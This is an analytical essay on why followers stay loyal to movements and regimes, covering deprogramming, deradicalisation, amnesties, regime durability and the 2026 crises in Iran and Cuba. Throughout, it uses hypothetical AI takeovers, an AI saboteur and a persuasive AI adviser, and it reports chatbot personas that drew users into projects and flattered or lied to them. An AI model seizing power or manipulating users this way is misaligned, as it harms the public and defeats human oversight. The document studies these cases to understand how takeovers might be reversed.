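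Psychologists disagreed too. The American Psychological Association set up a task force under Margaret Singer, a prominent supporter of the brainwashing theory, to study deceptive methods of persuasion and control. In 1987 the association rejected the task force's report as lacking scientific rigour and balance. It also said it had too little information to take a position of its own, so the decision did not show that such groups were harmless.

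Former members cannot easily settle the question, because what they say depends partly on how they left. When the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left new religious movements on their own, most felt wiser for the experience and few said they had been brainwashed. People whom deprogrammers had removed were more likely to say they had been, perhaps because their groups had been more controlling, or because the deprogrammers had taught them that explanation. Samples also differ widely in how members left. In one survey of 426 former members, deprogrammers had removed 70%. In another, of 301, they had removed 13%, and 60% had left without any intervention.

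By the 1990s most practitioners had switched to exit counselling, in which the member agrees to a meeting and can walk out. The counsellor, often a former member, supplies information the group has withheld. No randomised trial has compared this with leaving people alone.

### Leaving without giving up the beliefs

Followers can stop taking part in a movement (disengagement) without giving up its beliefs (deradicalisation), or give up its beliefs without leaving. In a 2017 study of 87 autobiographies by former members of terrorist groups, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues reported that disillusionment with the group's strategy, quarrels with its leaders and exhaustion drove more departures than loss of faith in the ideology.

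Few convicted terrorists seem to return to terrorism. Andrew Silke and John Morrison reported in 2020 that of 196 people released from prison in England and Wales between 2013 and 2019 after terrorism convictions, six (3%) were convicted of another terrorist offence. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the police do not catch everyone and some of the 196 had been free for only a few months. Close surveillance may also have deterred people whose beliefs had not changed.

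This low rate makes it very hard to show that an exit programme works. Suppose 3% reoffend without a programme and 1.5% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.015² ≈ 1,530

people in each group, or more than 3,000 in all. At the rate in Silke and Morrison's figures, England and Wales would take over a century to release that many.

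Success rates published by deradicalisation programmes are, by themselves, weak evidence that the programmes work. EXIT-Deutschland, which helps people leave the German far right, has reported that about 3% of its participants relapse, but those participants had asked for help, so many might have left anyway. Saudi Arabia at first claimed almost no failures among the graduates of its rehabilitation programme, but in 2009 it published a list of 85 wanted terrorism suspects, 11 of whom had been through the programme.

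The best-known comparison comes from Sri Lanka, where the army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement, in 2009. David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues found that captured members who went through a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme in their answers than members who received a minimal version. But nobody had assigned them at random, and people in a victorious government's custody have good reason to give moderate answers. They also no longer had a movement to rejoin.

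Disengagement may be enough to reverse a seizure of power. If police officers in the persuaded country stop enforcing the AI adviser's orders, whether they still admire it matters little unless somebody later tries to bring it back.

### Sunk costs and small steps

A sunk cost is one that a person cannot recover, so it should not affect their next decision, but it often seems to. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive investing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. After hearing whether that division had done well or badly, they all divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division $13.1 million on average. The other three groups gave it averages of $8.4 million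 to $9.4 million.

Giving more to a struggling division can be sensible, but that does not explain why people did it mainly when the failure was their own. Later results are mixed. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of the effect in marketing decisions, but a 2012 review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled more than 150 samples and found that sunk costs and personal responsibility both made people more likely to persist. Most of these participants were making decisions about imaginary money, which is very different from deciding whether to leave a movement after ten years.

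Followers who have made large sacrifices may also stay for a rational reason. Suppose a recruit values life in the movement at 50 and ordinary life at 70, so leaving would be better. The recruit then quits a job, gives away their savings and stops speaking to their family, which reduces the value of ordinary life to 40. Staying is now the better choice, even for someone who ignores sunk costs. Pointing out the sunk cost fallacy will not get this person out, but a job offer and renewed contact with their family might. Galanter's finding about weak outside ties fits this explanation, although his recruits had weak ties before they joined.

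Movements often make small demands before large ones. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. Reviews of later experiments found a much smaller average effect. Even a weak effect could add up over many steps, but at each step some of the people who would have refused the next one also leave. So the followers who remain after twenty steps may have been unusually compliant from the start, rather than ordinary people changed by the steps.

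### Shared guilt

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes one of the worst cases of followers who stayed. In July 1942 about 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, mostly middle-aged Germans from Hamburg, received orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. Others slipped away once the shooting began, but most kept going, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 it had shot at least 38,000.

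Browning emphasised conformity, deference to authority and the way killing became easier with practice. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, argued that the men killed because they hated Jews. Both relied heavily on interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had strong reason to portray themselves as reluctant.

Germans who had taken part in the regime's crimes now had a reason to fear defeat, whatever made them start. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary in March 1943 that the regime was in too deep on the Jewish question to turn back, and that this was an advantage because people who have burned their bridges fight harder. No one can measure how much this fear prolonged the war. Germans also kept fighting because they dreaded the Soviet army and because their own side executed deserters.

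Unlike the other bonds, complicity can outlast belief. A policeman who has stopped believing in the cause can still expect to be hanged if it loses. Violent takeovers should create more complicit followers than peaceful ones, since they require more people to commit serious crimes. But a persuasive ruler's officials can also become complicit. An official in the persuaded country who has falsified evidence against a journalist may need the AI adviser to stay in power as much as any soldier in the blacked-out country needs the saboteur to.

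### Do believers double down when a prophecy fails?

According to a famous theory, proof that a belief is false can make committed people cling to it more tightly. The theory drew on events in the Chicago area in 1954. Dorothy Martin, who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter infiltrated the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that after no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off, and her followers, who had avoided publicity, began seeking converts. They explained this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

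Archival records contradict much of that story. Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses magazines of the time and Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had written to editors about the prophecy and announced a book of her teachings. Martin told a visitor that her job until the flood was to gather followers. Soon after the prophecy failed, she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. The group dissolved, and the 24 volumes of teachings that followers later published do not promote the prophecy.

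The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he walked out and told Laughead that his own faith was wavering. Laughead tried to reassure him with a speech that became some of the best evidence for the theory. "I've cut every bridge," he said, and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote her message about the cancelled flood.

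Thomas Kelly also lists studies of other groups, including a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions reduced enthusiasm or recruitment. Some scholars of religion still maintain that many movements survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find, and that two of the five groups counted as survivors in one influential review had fallen apart immediately.

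He found no record, though, that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted, so he infers from their silence that they gave up the prophecy. They and Martin all went on believing in messages from space, so they abandoned one prediction but kept the worldview that had made it plausible. Citizens of the persuaded country might similarly drop the AI adviser's failed economic forecast but still think that a machine should run the economy.

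Laboratory evidence for dissonance has weakened as well. The theory implies that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more if they feel they chose to write it. David Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants and reported in 2024 that feeling free to choose made no difference. Writing the essay did shift opinions, so acting for a cause may still strengthen belief in it for some reason other than dissonance.

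### Ways out

Frightened followers need to believe that leaving is safer than staying. Between 1987 and the late 2000s, the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted tens of thousands of young people and made many of them kill. From 2000 an amnesty law let rebels who surrendered and renounced violence avoid prosecution, and more than 26,000 people from various groups used it. Local radio stations broadcast appeals from fighters who had gone home, often by name, to show those still in the bush that the offer was real. The economists Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes compared areas with good and poor reception, which depended partly on hills, and reported in 2020 that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths.

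An amnesty open to everyone at any time gives nobody a reason to hurry. Suppose an official will receive 20 years in prison if a colleague exposes the regime's crimes, and the chance of that is *p*. Staying silent then means 20*p* years on average. If the first person to confess gets two years and the others get nothing off, confessing is better when

20*p* > 2, or *p* > 10%.

If everyone can have the two-year sentence, even after a colleague has talked, an official who waits faces an expected sentence of only 2*p* years. That is never more than two, so nobody gains by confessing first. American competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels by giving full immunity only to the first company that confesses. This rule also makes each official suspect the others, which raises *p*. But once someone has confessed, everyone else faces 20 years and has good reason to fight on. A large regime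 may need a sliding scale instead, with smaller reductions for those who confess later.

Italy gave much shorter sentences to members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, and similar organisations if they informed on their comrades. Patrizio Peci began talking to investigators in 1980 and helped them arrest dozens of people. The Red Brigades then kidnapped and murdered his brother. A promise of leniency is therefore worth little unless the state also protects the defector's family.

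Rulers and senior officials have a different problem, because the people promising them safety will soon have the power to break the promise. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue in *Dealing with Dictators* that this gave the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi reason to refuse offers of asylum in 2011, although rebels killed him months later. They studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to be severely punished if the new democracy kept a constitution written under the dictatorship. Chile's, for example, gave Augusto Pinochet's allies seats in the senate and let the armed forces choose their own commander. But a ruler strong enough to impose a constitution may also be too strong to punish. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the constitution's effect from the ruler's strength using measures such as the strength of the state before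 the transition, but a strong state could also protect a former dictator in other ways.

Such guarantees also mean that the seizure of power is only partly reversed. South Africa's transitional constitution protected soldiers, police and civil servants from being replaced, and one critic argued that the economy, the courts and the security forces stayed largely in the same hands as under apartheid.

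Leniency toward defectors is unjust to their victims. Marco Barbone, who murdered the Italian journalist Walter Tobagi in 1980, informed on his comrades and was released about three years after his arrest. South Africa tried to reduce the injustice by granting amnesty only to people who disclosed everything they had done for political reasons. Of 7,112 applicants, 849 received it. The police officers who sought amnesty for the death of the activist Steve Biko did not, yet no court has ever convicted anyone of killing him. Amnesties may also encourage later conspirators, who can expect the same terms. But if leniency ends a dictatorship a year earlier, it may spare people who would have become its victims.

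### People who act for AI systems

Almost nothing is known about followers of AI systems, and the main evidence comes from one person's reading of social media. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez described what she saw in hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. From April 2025, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious character with its own name. They posted messages it had written, typically about consciousness, AI rights and a mystical "Spiral". Some published "seeds", prompts intended to produce similar characters in other people's chatbots. Others saved descriptions of a character to recreate it on another company's model.

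In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 article for the non-profit CivAI, Lopez estimated that about 30% of these characters had led users into projects such as founding an online community or writing a manifesto. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports her rough estimate of 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. Few people seem to have listened. Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026) notes that many of the accounts drew little or no response.

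Lopez selected accounts for their unusual posts, had no comparison group, and could not always tell whether a person sincerely believed, was playing a role or had pasted in the chatbot's words. One reader objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that people who think an AI is conscious and suffering would naturally try to help it, so their behaviour might be misguided altruism. Lopez replied that many also enjoyed the special importance the chatbot gave them. Evidence about what the chatbot is might persuade an altruist to leave, while someone who enjoys feeling chosen might need another source of status.

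About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. A year later, about half of the accounts she had first recorded were still devoted to the subject, according to TechRepublic, even though OpenAI had by then retired the model from ChatGPT. If both figures describe the same set of accounts, most of the people who left did so early. Many of Barker's converts also left early, while a minority stayed, but accounts can stop posting for many reasons.

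People who recovered often did so after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie. One user said they had believed a chatbot character's claims for six months, until a newer model from another company challenged them. The character then said it had only been trying to please the user. CivAI warns that it may have made this confession to please the user too.

Former believers have also begun to help one another. Michigan Public (2026) describes a support group that grew out of Etienne Brisson's search for people with similar experiences. Of the first ten or so who answered him, six reported a death or a hospital stay. At first, members spent much of their time reading chat transcripts together and learning how language models work. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from a similar online community for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Such samples consist mainly of people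 who got out, so they provide little evidence about those still involved.

These users at least knew they were acting for a chatbot, but an AI system could also hire people who never learn whom they are working for. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. They said their recruiters had told them it was a prank for a television show. The women didn't need to believe in a cause, so there was none that anyone could have persuaded them to abandon.

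A recruit who was deceived about who they work for should be easy to win back once they know the truth, because they have no loyalty to the real employer and may be furious at the deception. In 1988 California's supreme court let two former members sue the Unification Church for fraud because its recruiters had hidden who they were. But a recruit who is still deceived has no reason to try to leave. If the blacked-out country offered an amnesty to people who had helped the saboteur, an engineer who thinks he has been maintaining servers for a foreign bank wouldn't know that it applied to him.

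Telling a recruit who he really worked for also frightens him, because he learns that he has helped commit a serious crime. If investigators named the real employer but waited a month to announce an amnesty, only the saboteur would be offering him protection during that month.

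## How long do regimes last according to how they took power?

Shared danger and shared guilt can keep followers loyal to a movement, and they seem to do the same for some governments. Autocracies that grew out of violent revolutions have lasted far longer than others. Coups also rely on force, but the military governments that follow them have often fallen within ten years.

### When does a regime end?

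*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences their decisions. Egypt's regime therefore continued after Islamists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, because another officer from his inner circle took over. In Iran, one autocratic regime ended and another began when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979.

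The fall of a ruler is a poor sign that a country has recovered what it lost. In these data, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Other datasets go back further. The Historical Regimes Data, which Vilde Lunnan Djuve, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig published in 2020, cover more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds since 1789. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues studied every autocracy between 1900 and 2015 to see whether those that began in revolution lasted longer.

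### The record of revolutions

*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) counts a regime as revolutionary only if a mass movement from outside the state overthrew the old government by violence, the old army and police collapsed or nearly collapsed, and the new rulers tried to remake society. Only 20 regimes since 1900 qualify, including those of Russia, China, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. Nazi Germany does not qualify because Hitler took office through existing institutions and with the backing of state officials.

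Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other autocracies. These shares imply average hazard rates of

1 − 0.71^(1/30) ≈ 1.1% a year for revolutionary regimes, and

1 − 0.19^(1/30) ≈ 5.4% a year for the others.

If those rates were constant, half of the ordinary autocracies would be gone after 12 or 13 years, and half of the revolutionary ones after about 60.

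The difference remains after adjusting for national income, economic growth, oil wealth and the type of autocracy. Strong ruling parties seem to explain part of it. In a given year, revolutionary regimes are about a fifth as likely to end as other autocracies, but a little under half as likely as other autocracies run by a party.

### How could a revolution make a regime last?

New revolutionary governments are usually weak. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba without a party until 1965, and Iran's revolutionaries began with a disorganised militia. Levitsky and Way argue that such governments then provoke a conflict that either destroys or strengthens them.

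Most weak governments look for allies, but revolutionaries tend to attack powerful interests straight away. The Bolsheviks abolished private property in Russia and refused to pay its foreign debts. Castro tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America, against the advice of his Soviet patrons. Measures like these provoke resistance at home and abroad, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war.

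War gives the new leaders a reason to stay united, because they expect to fall together. Leon Trotsky, a hero of Russia's revolution, despised Stalin but pledged loyalty to the ruling group that had excluded him. The threat from Western powers helped keep him and other dissidents from breaking with the party. By contrast, when an economic crisis and protests hit Zambia's one-party government in 1991, its members left in large numbers, and one of them said it would be stupid to go down with it.

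War also forces the rulers to build an army, usually from scratch and filled with comrades from the struggle and party officials. Cuba's army grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000. Officers who see the revolution as their own have little wish to overthrow the regime, and the military brought down only two of the 20 regimes, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. Stalin purged 90% of his top military officials in 1937 and 1938, and the army did not challenge him. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah tried to put party officials into an existing army, and the officers' resistance contributed to the coup that removed him in 1966.

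The same wars give rulers an excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners, independent churches and other groups with their own money or authority. People may still protest decades later, as they have in China and Iran, but they have few organisations that can keep a protest going. A society would need such organisations to reverse a takeover.

Revolutionary regimes gradually lose some of these strengths. The leaders' unity weakens first, as the founders die and ambition replaces fear. Officers also become less willing to shoot at crowds, because later generations did not fight for the revolution. In the late 1980s, Soviet leaders struggled to get their armed forces to suppress protests. Surveillance and a weak civil society last longer. A low average hazard rate may therefore hide a risk that rises as the regime ages.

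### Revolutions that failed early

War sometimes destroys the regime. Finland's revolutionary government lasted from January to April 1918, and Hungary's from March to July 1919. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after four years, and the United States and its Afghan allies drove out the Taliban in 2001, after five. All four governments ruled small countries exposed to foreign attack.

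The governments of Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau moderated their programmes and so avoided that kind of war. Levitsky and Way think this helped them at first but left them with divided leaders, less loyal armies and surviving rivals. Bolivia's government fell to a coup after 12 years, and Guinea-Bissau's fell to a military rebellion after 25. Algeria's survived, but went through a civil war in the 1990s.

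Some revolutionary movements regain power after their regime falls. The Taliban returned in 2021, after twenty years of fighting. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega and the Sandinistas lost an election in 1990, won one in 2006 and have since dismantled the country's democracy. A list of regimes' start and end dates can therefore make a reversal look more complete than it was.

### The record of coups

A coup needs far fewer people than a revolution, because a group of officers can take over an existing state. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them succeeded.

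In 1999 Barbara Geddes reported that regimes run by the military as an institution had lasted about nine years on average, compared with about 15 for regimes dominated by one person and about 23 for those run by a single party. She argued that most officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. Unlike party politicians, they can return to the barracks, and when they disagree over policy they would rather do that than risk fighting one another.

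A military ruler's colleagues also have weapons, and they have seen that a coup can work. In Nigeria, officers overthrew military rulers in July 1966, 1975 and 1985. In 1990 John Londregan and Keith Poole found that one coup made another much more likely, even after they took poverty into account.

However, Geddes's averages group regimes by who governs rather than by how they took power. A coup leader who sidelines the other officers and rules alone counts as a personal ruler, and one who builds a strong party may count as the head of a party regime. The military category includes only the remaining coups, so it makes regimes founded by coup look more fragile than they are. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya by coup in 1969 and ruled for 42 years. The regime that army officers founded in Egypt in 1952 lasted until 2011.

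Other rulers are already in office when they seize more power, for example by closing parliament or abolishing limits on their own terms. Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup have catalogued more than 200 such cases since 1913. These rulers are hard to compare with coup leaders because someone who abolishes term limits in their tenth year has already outlasted the many coup leaders who fall in their first.

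Measuring survival from the day of the seizure only partly solves this problem. Suppose every ruler faces a 10% risk of losing power in each of their first five years and a 2% risk in each later year. A new coup leader has a 53% chance of surviving the next ten years, while a ruler who abolishes term limits after five years in office has an 82% chance, even though both face the same risks at the same stage of their rule. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found a similar pattern in a 1989 study of African leaders, whose risk of losing power fell the longer they had held it.

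The second ruler's seizure of power is still harder to reverse, because they have had five years to appoint loyal judges and generals. If they first won office by election, they may also have many sincere supporters.

### What the records say about force and persuasion

Regimes that took power by force therefore vary widely in how long they last. Officers who seize a state by force often lose it within a few years, while revolutionaries often keep it for generations. Much of the difference may come from the revolutionaries' beliefs and organisation. A revolution needs people who will risk their lives for a cause before it can pay or protect them. Because revolutionary regimes arise from both violence and conviction, the survival figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

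Iran still has both. Izadi's *Why Washington keeps misreading Iran* describes networks in mosques, universities and the civil service that can quickly bring government supporters onto the streets. In Izadi's 2024 national survey, 30% of Iranians wanted regime change, 57% preferred gradual reform and 13% preferred things as they were. In a more recent survey by Daniel Tavana and colleagues, 57% said they supported the Islamic Republic when asked directly, while a list experiment put support at 47%. Some of that gap may arise because list experiments can undercount support, as Frye and colleagues found in Russia. Even the lower figure implies that tens of millions of people support the government, which also shoots protesters.

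Neither of the two hypothetical countries has a close match in these data. The saboteur in the blacked-out country is most like a coup leader, because it takes over a state that others built and must rely on soldiers and engineers with loyalties of their own. The AI adviser in the persuaded country rose through existing institutions. It would not have a group of leaders hardened by war, and the country's parties, churches and unions would still exist when it took control. But it could slowly weaken them through the budget and the courts, without needing a war to justify doing so.

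### Do revolutions themselves make regimes last?

The figure of 71% is based on very few regimes. It appears to leave out Finland and Hungary, whose revolutionary governments fell before the end of their first calendar year. With both countries included, the figure calculated from Levitsky and Way's dates is about 64%. The figure for other autocracies might fall too if it included every government that lasted only a few months.

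With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Even 50% is far above 19%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the cases are not fully independent. By 2022, 11 of the 20 regimes had ended, and four of those fell in 1990 or 1991, as communist governments collapsed across Europe.

The other nine were still in power in 2022. The statistical method counts their years in power so far without assuming an end date. It provides little information about survival beyond 70 years, because hardly any regimes have lasted that long.

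Selection is a more serious problem, because the countries that have revolutions might have had long-lasting governments anyway. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or have just lost a war, conditions that normally make governments fragile. This is a good answer about countries, but it does not rule out selection among movements. The communists of China and Vietnam had built disciplined armies before they took power, and a weaker movement would probably have lost. War also removes weak governments after they take power, so the revolutionary regimes that survived it could look durable even if it had strengthened none of them.

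Cuba and Iran are better evidence that conflict can strengthen a regime, because their revolutionaries won quickly and built most of their armies and security services later, under threat. But two cases are too few to tell how often this happens.

*Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), a review of Levitsky and Way's book of the same name, raises another possibility, that the communist way of organising a state might matter more than the revolution. Only six of the 20 regimes ended up with united leaders, a strong and loyal security apparatus and no independent rivals. Five of them (the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania) were communist, and many scholars would also call the sixth, Angola, communist. Mexico's and Iran's regimes lasted for decades without all three strengths, and Algeria's, which has oil, did so with only one.

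The reviewer also questions why Levitsky and Way excluded 13 regimes as foreign-controlled. Six of these were the communist governments of eastern Europe, which had no revolution of their own but lasted about forty years. Most of them had the same strengths as the revolutionary regimes. They collapsed in 1989, when Soviet troops did not intervene, which suggests that Levitsky and Way were right to treat them separately. But the excluded group also contains North Korea, Laos and Mongolia, which scholars usually regard as revolutionary. All three had long-lived communist regimes, so including them would probably strengthen the main finding but make it harder to separate the effect of revolution from that of communism.

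### Iran and Cuba in 2026

Two of the surviving revolutionary regimes, including Iran's, came under extreme pressure in 2026. On 28 February, weeks after Iran's government had violently suppressed mass protests, American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The American president and the Israeli prime minister urged Iranians to take control of their country. *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade, 2026) found no credible reports of significant defections among military leaders in the following weeks, and no sign of an uprising.

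Levitsky and Way would have predicted this, but Asadzade's explanation also includes fear of chaos and anger at foreign attackers. Some people who had protested against the government joined rallies in its support. Citizens of a bombed country might react the same way even if their government had come to power by coup or election.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him a week after the strike. His whereabouts were still unknown in July, according to Hafezi and McDowall's *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026). At the end of August, Fortune's *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (2026) described serious differences over the country's future. Later accounts disagree about who governs. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported in November that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats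 dominated decisions, but in December Azizi wrote in *Tehran Games* (2026) that Mojtaba was consolidating his power.

Geddes and colleagues consider a regime over when the rules about which group its leaders come from change. As early as March, Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*, considered the growing power of the Revolutionary Guards more important than the succession. If the Guards' generals have permanently replaced the clerics as the people who choose Iran's leaders, researchers might one day record that the 1979 regime ended in 2026, even though the Islamic Republic kept its name and most of its officials and came no closer to democracy.

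Cuba was already in deep crisis when American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bustamante's *With Maduro Gone, Is Cuba Ready to Fall?* (2026). Maduro's government had supplied the island with oil. The United States then threatened tariffs on countries that sent Cuba fuel, and by late June Cuba had received only one shipment of oil that year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. state secretary is lying in denying fuel blockade against Cuba* (2026).

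The Elcano Royal Institute judged in *Is the Cuban regime the next to fall?* that the regime was extremely likely to end by the middle of the summer. In early December, Miguel Díaz-Canel was still president and head of the Communist Party. State media outlet Cubadebate's *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos* (2026) reports his meeting with Colombian politicians and includes a forecast that electricity demand would exceed supply by 1,680 megawatts. He had said in June that economic reforms would not change the political system, according to Diario de Cuba's *Díaz-Canel ratifica que los cubanos seguirán sometidos al socialismo* (2026).

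One year of survival is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. At the ordinary hazard rate of 5.4% a year, two regimes would both survive a given year about 90% of the time. A crisis raises the risk, but even if crises like these brought down half of all ordinary autocracies within a year, two such autocracies would both survive a quarter of the time.

The theory also makes conflicting predictions. Leaders should become less united as the founders die, but a new foreign threat should unite them again. American pressure is likely to help Cuban hardliners argue that a besieged island cannot tolerate dissent, according to BTI (2026), a German index of political and economic change. Raúl Castro, who fought in the revolution, is 95 and holds no office but still anchors the system, according to Santos (2026), in *Raúl Castro in 2026, Cuba's Government Explained*. If senior officials began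 to defect after his death while American pressure continued, that would suggest that losing the founders matters more than facing a foreign threat. If they stayed loyal, it would be hard to tell whether the 1959 revolution or the 2026 blockade had kept them united.

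## Do victories won without violence last longer?

Revolutionaries who win by violence have often kept power for decades, but few have let voters remove them. Movements that win through strikes, boycotts and marches more often lead to democracy, and the democracies that follow them have tended to last longer than those that follow armed struggles. But much of the evidence comes from the decades around the end of the Cold War, when protest was unusually successful.

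### How researchers count campaigns

In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, then a graduate student writing about terrorism, attended a workshop on nonviolent resistance and suspected that its famous successes were outliers. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study to test this.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It defined a campaign as a continuous series of observable actions with a political objective. A campaign could last days or years, but unlike a riot, it had recognisable leaders and often a name. With a few exceptions, it also had to seek to end a regime, remove a foreign occupier or secede. The American civil rights movement sought none of these, so it is not in the data.

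Stephan and Chenoweth drew their nonviolent campaigns from books and articles about nonviolent conflict, then asked experts which cases were wrong or missing. Most of the violent campaigns came from a list of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They classified a campaign as violent if it used a significant amount of violence, and as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result.

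By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. Bartkowski (2017), who works for an organisation that promotes civil resistance, reports figures from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book on what happened next:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy five years after a success | 57% | 6% |
| Democracy five years after a failure | 35% | 4% |
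| Civil war within ten years | 28% | 42% |

Countries where nonviolent campaigns had failed were much more likely to be democracies five years later than countries where violent campaigns had succeeded. Bartkowski takes this as a sign that nonviolent movements help democracy even when they lose. It could also mean that such movements tend to arise in countries that were already more likely to become or stay democratic.

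### How long do the new democracies last?

Bayer, Bethke and Lambach (2016), in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance*, looked beyond the first five years. They studied 112 democracies that replaced autocracies between 1955 and 2006, according to Peace Science Digest's *Nonviolent Resistance Creates Strong Democracies*. A democracy could break down through a military coup, a rebellion or an elected leader who began to rule unconstitutionally. Democracies survived a median of 47 years after a transition with a nonviolent campaign and five years after one with a violent campaign. Bartkowski gives a figure of nine years for transitions without mass resistance, usually because the old elite managed the change itself.

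The 47-year figure must be based on very few cases. The data stop in 2006, so researchers could have followed a democracy for that long only if it began before 1960.

Bayer and colleagues got a more modest result when they used statistical methods that allow for other differences between countries, including one that matches each democracy with similar ones. In these analyses, nonviolent resistance cut the hazard of breakdown by more than half. If the hazard were constant, halving it would double the median survival time from nine years to about 18. Reaching 47 years would take a cut of about 80%. Unless the hazard falls as democracies age, some of the gap between the medians probably comes from other advantages, such as wealth.

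Long campaigns seem to leave stronger democracies than short ones. In 2018 the sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar reported that, among 112 young democracies in 80 countries, those that followed longer unarmed campaigns tended to survive longer. He argued that a movement cannot keep going for years without building an organisation. In South Africa, unions and community groups spent much of the 1980s organising, and later supplied experienced leaders and a check on the new government. In Egypt, by contrast, President Hosni Mubarak fell after 18 days of protest in 2011, and the army overthrew his elected successor two years later.

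Selection could explain both Kadivar's finding and the long lives of revolutionary regimes. Long campaigns may occur mostly in countries that already have strong civic organisations, rather than create those organisations.

### Three countries in West Africa

*Nonviolent Resistance and Democratic Consolidation* (Lambach, Bayer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the possible reasons with three poor countries that had all been under military or one-party rule.

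In Benin, only 27% of people over 14 could read in 1992, about half the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Strikes and huge demonstrations in 1989 forced the ruler, Mathieu Kérékou, to call a national conference, which wrote a democratic constitution. Voters removed him in 1991, then brought him back in 1996 in place of his successor. When supporters seemed to be preparing a third term for him before the 2006 election, people marched under the slogan "don't touch my constitution", and he left office. People used the slogan again when the next president tried to get around the term limit.

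Charles Taylor began an armed rebellion in Liberia in 1989. The war killed between 150,000 and 250,000 people in a country of about three million. Taylor won the presidency in 1997 with his army still fully armed, and new militias were fighting him by 2000.

Guinea-Bissau's ruler introduced elections and won the first one, in 1994. Citizens had taken little part in the change, and the old political and military elites kept most of their power. The army's chief of staff overthrew him after a civil war, and officers carried out successful coups in 2003, 2009 and 2012.

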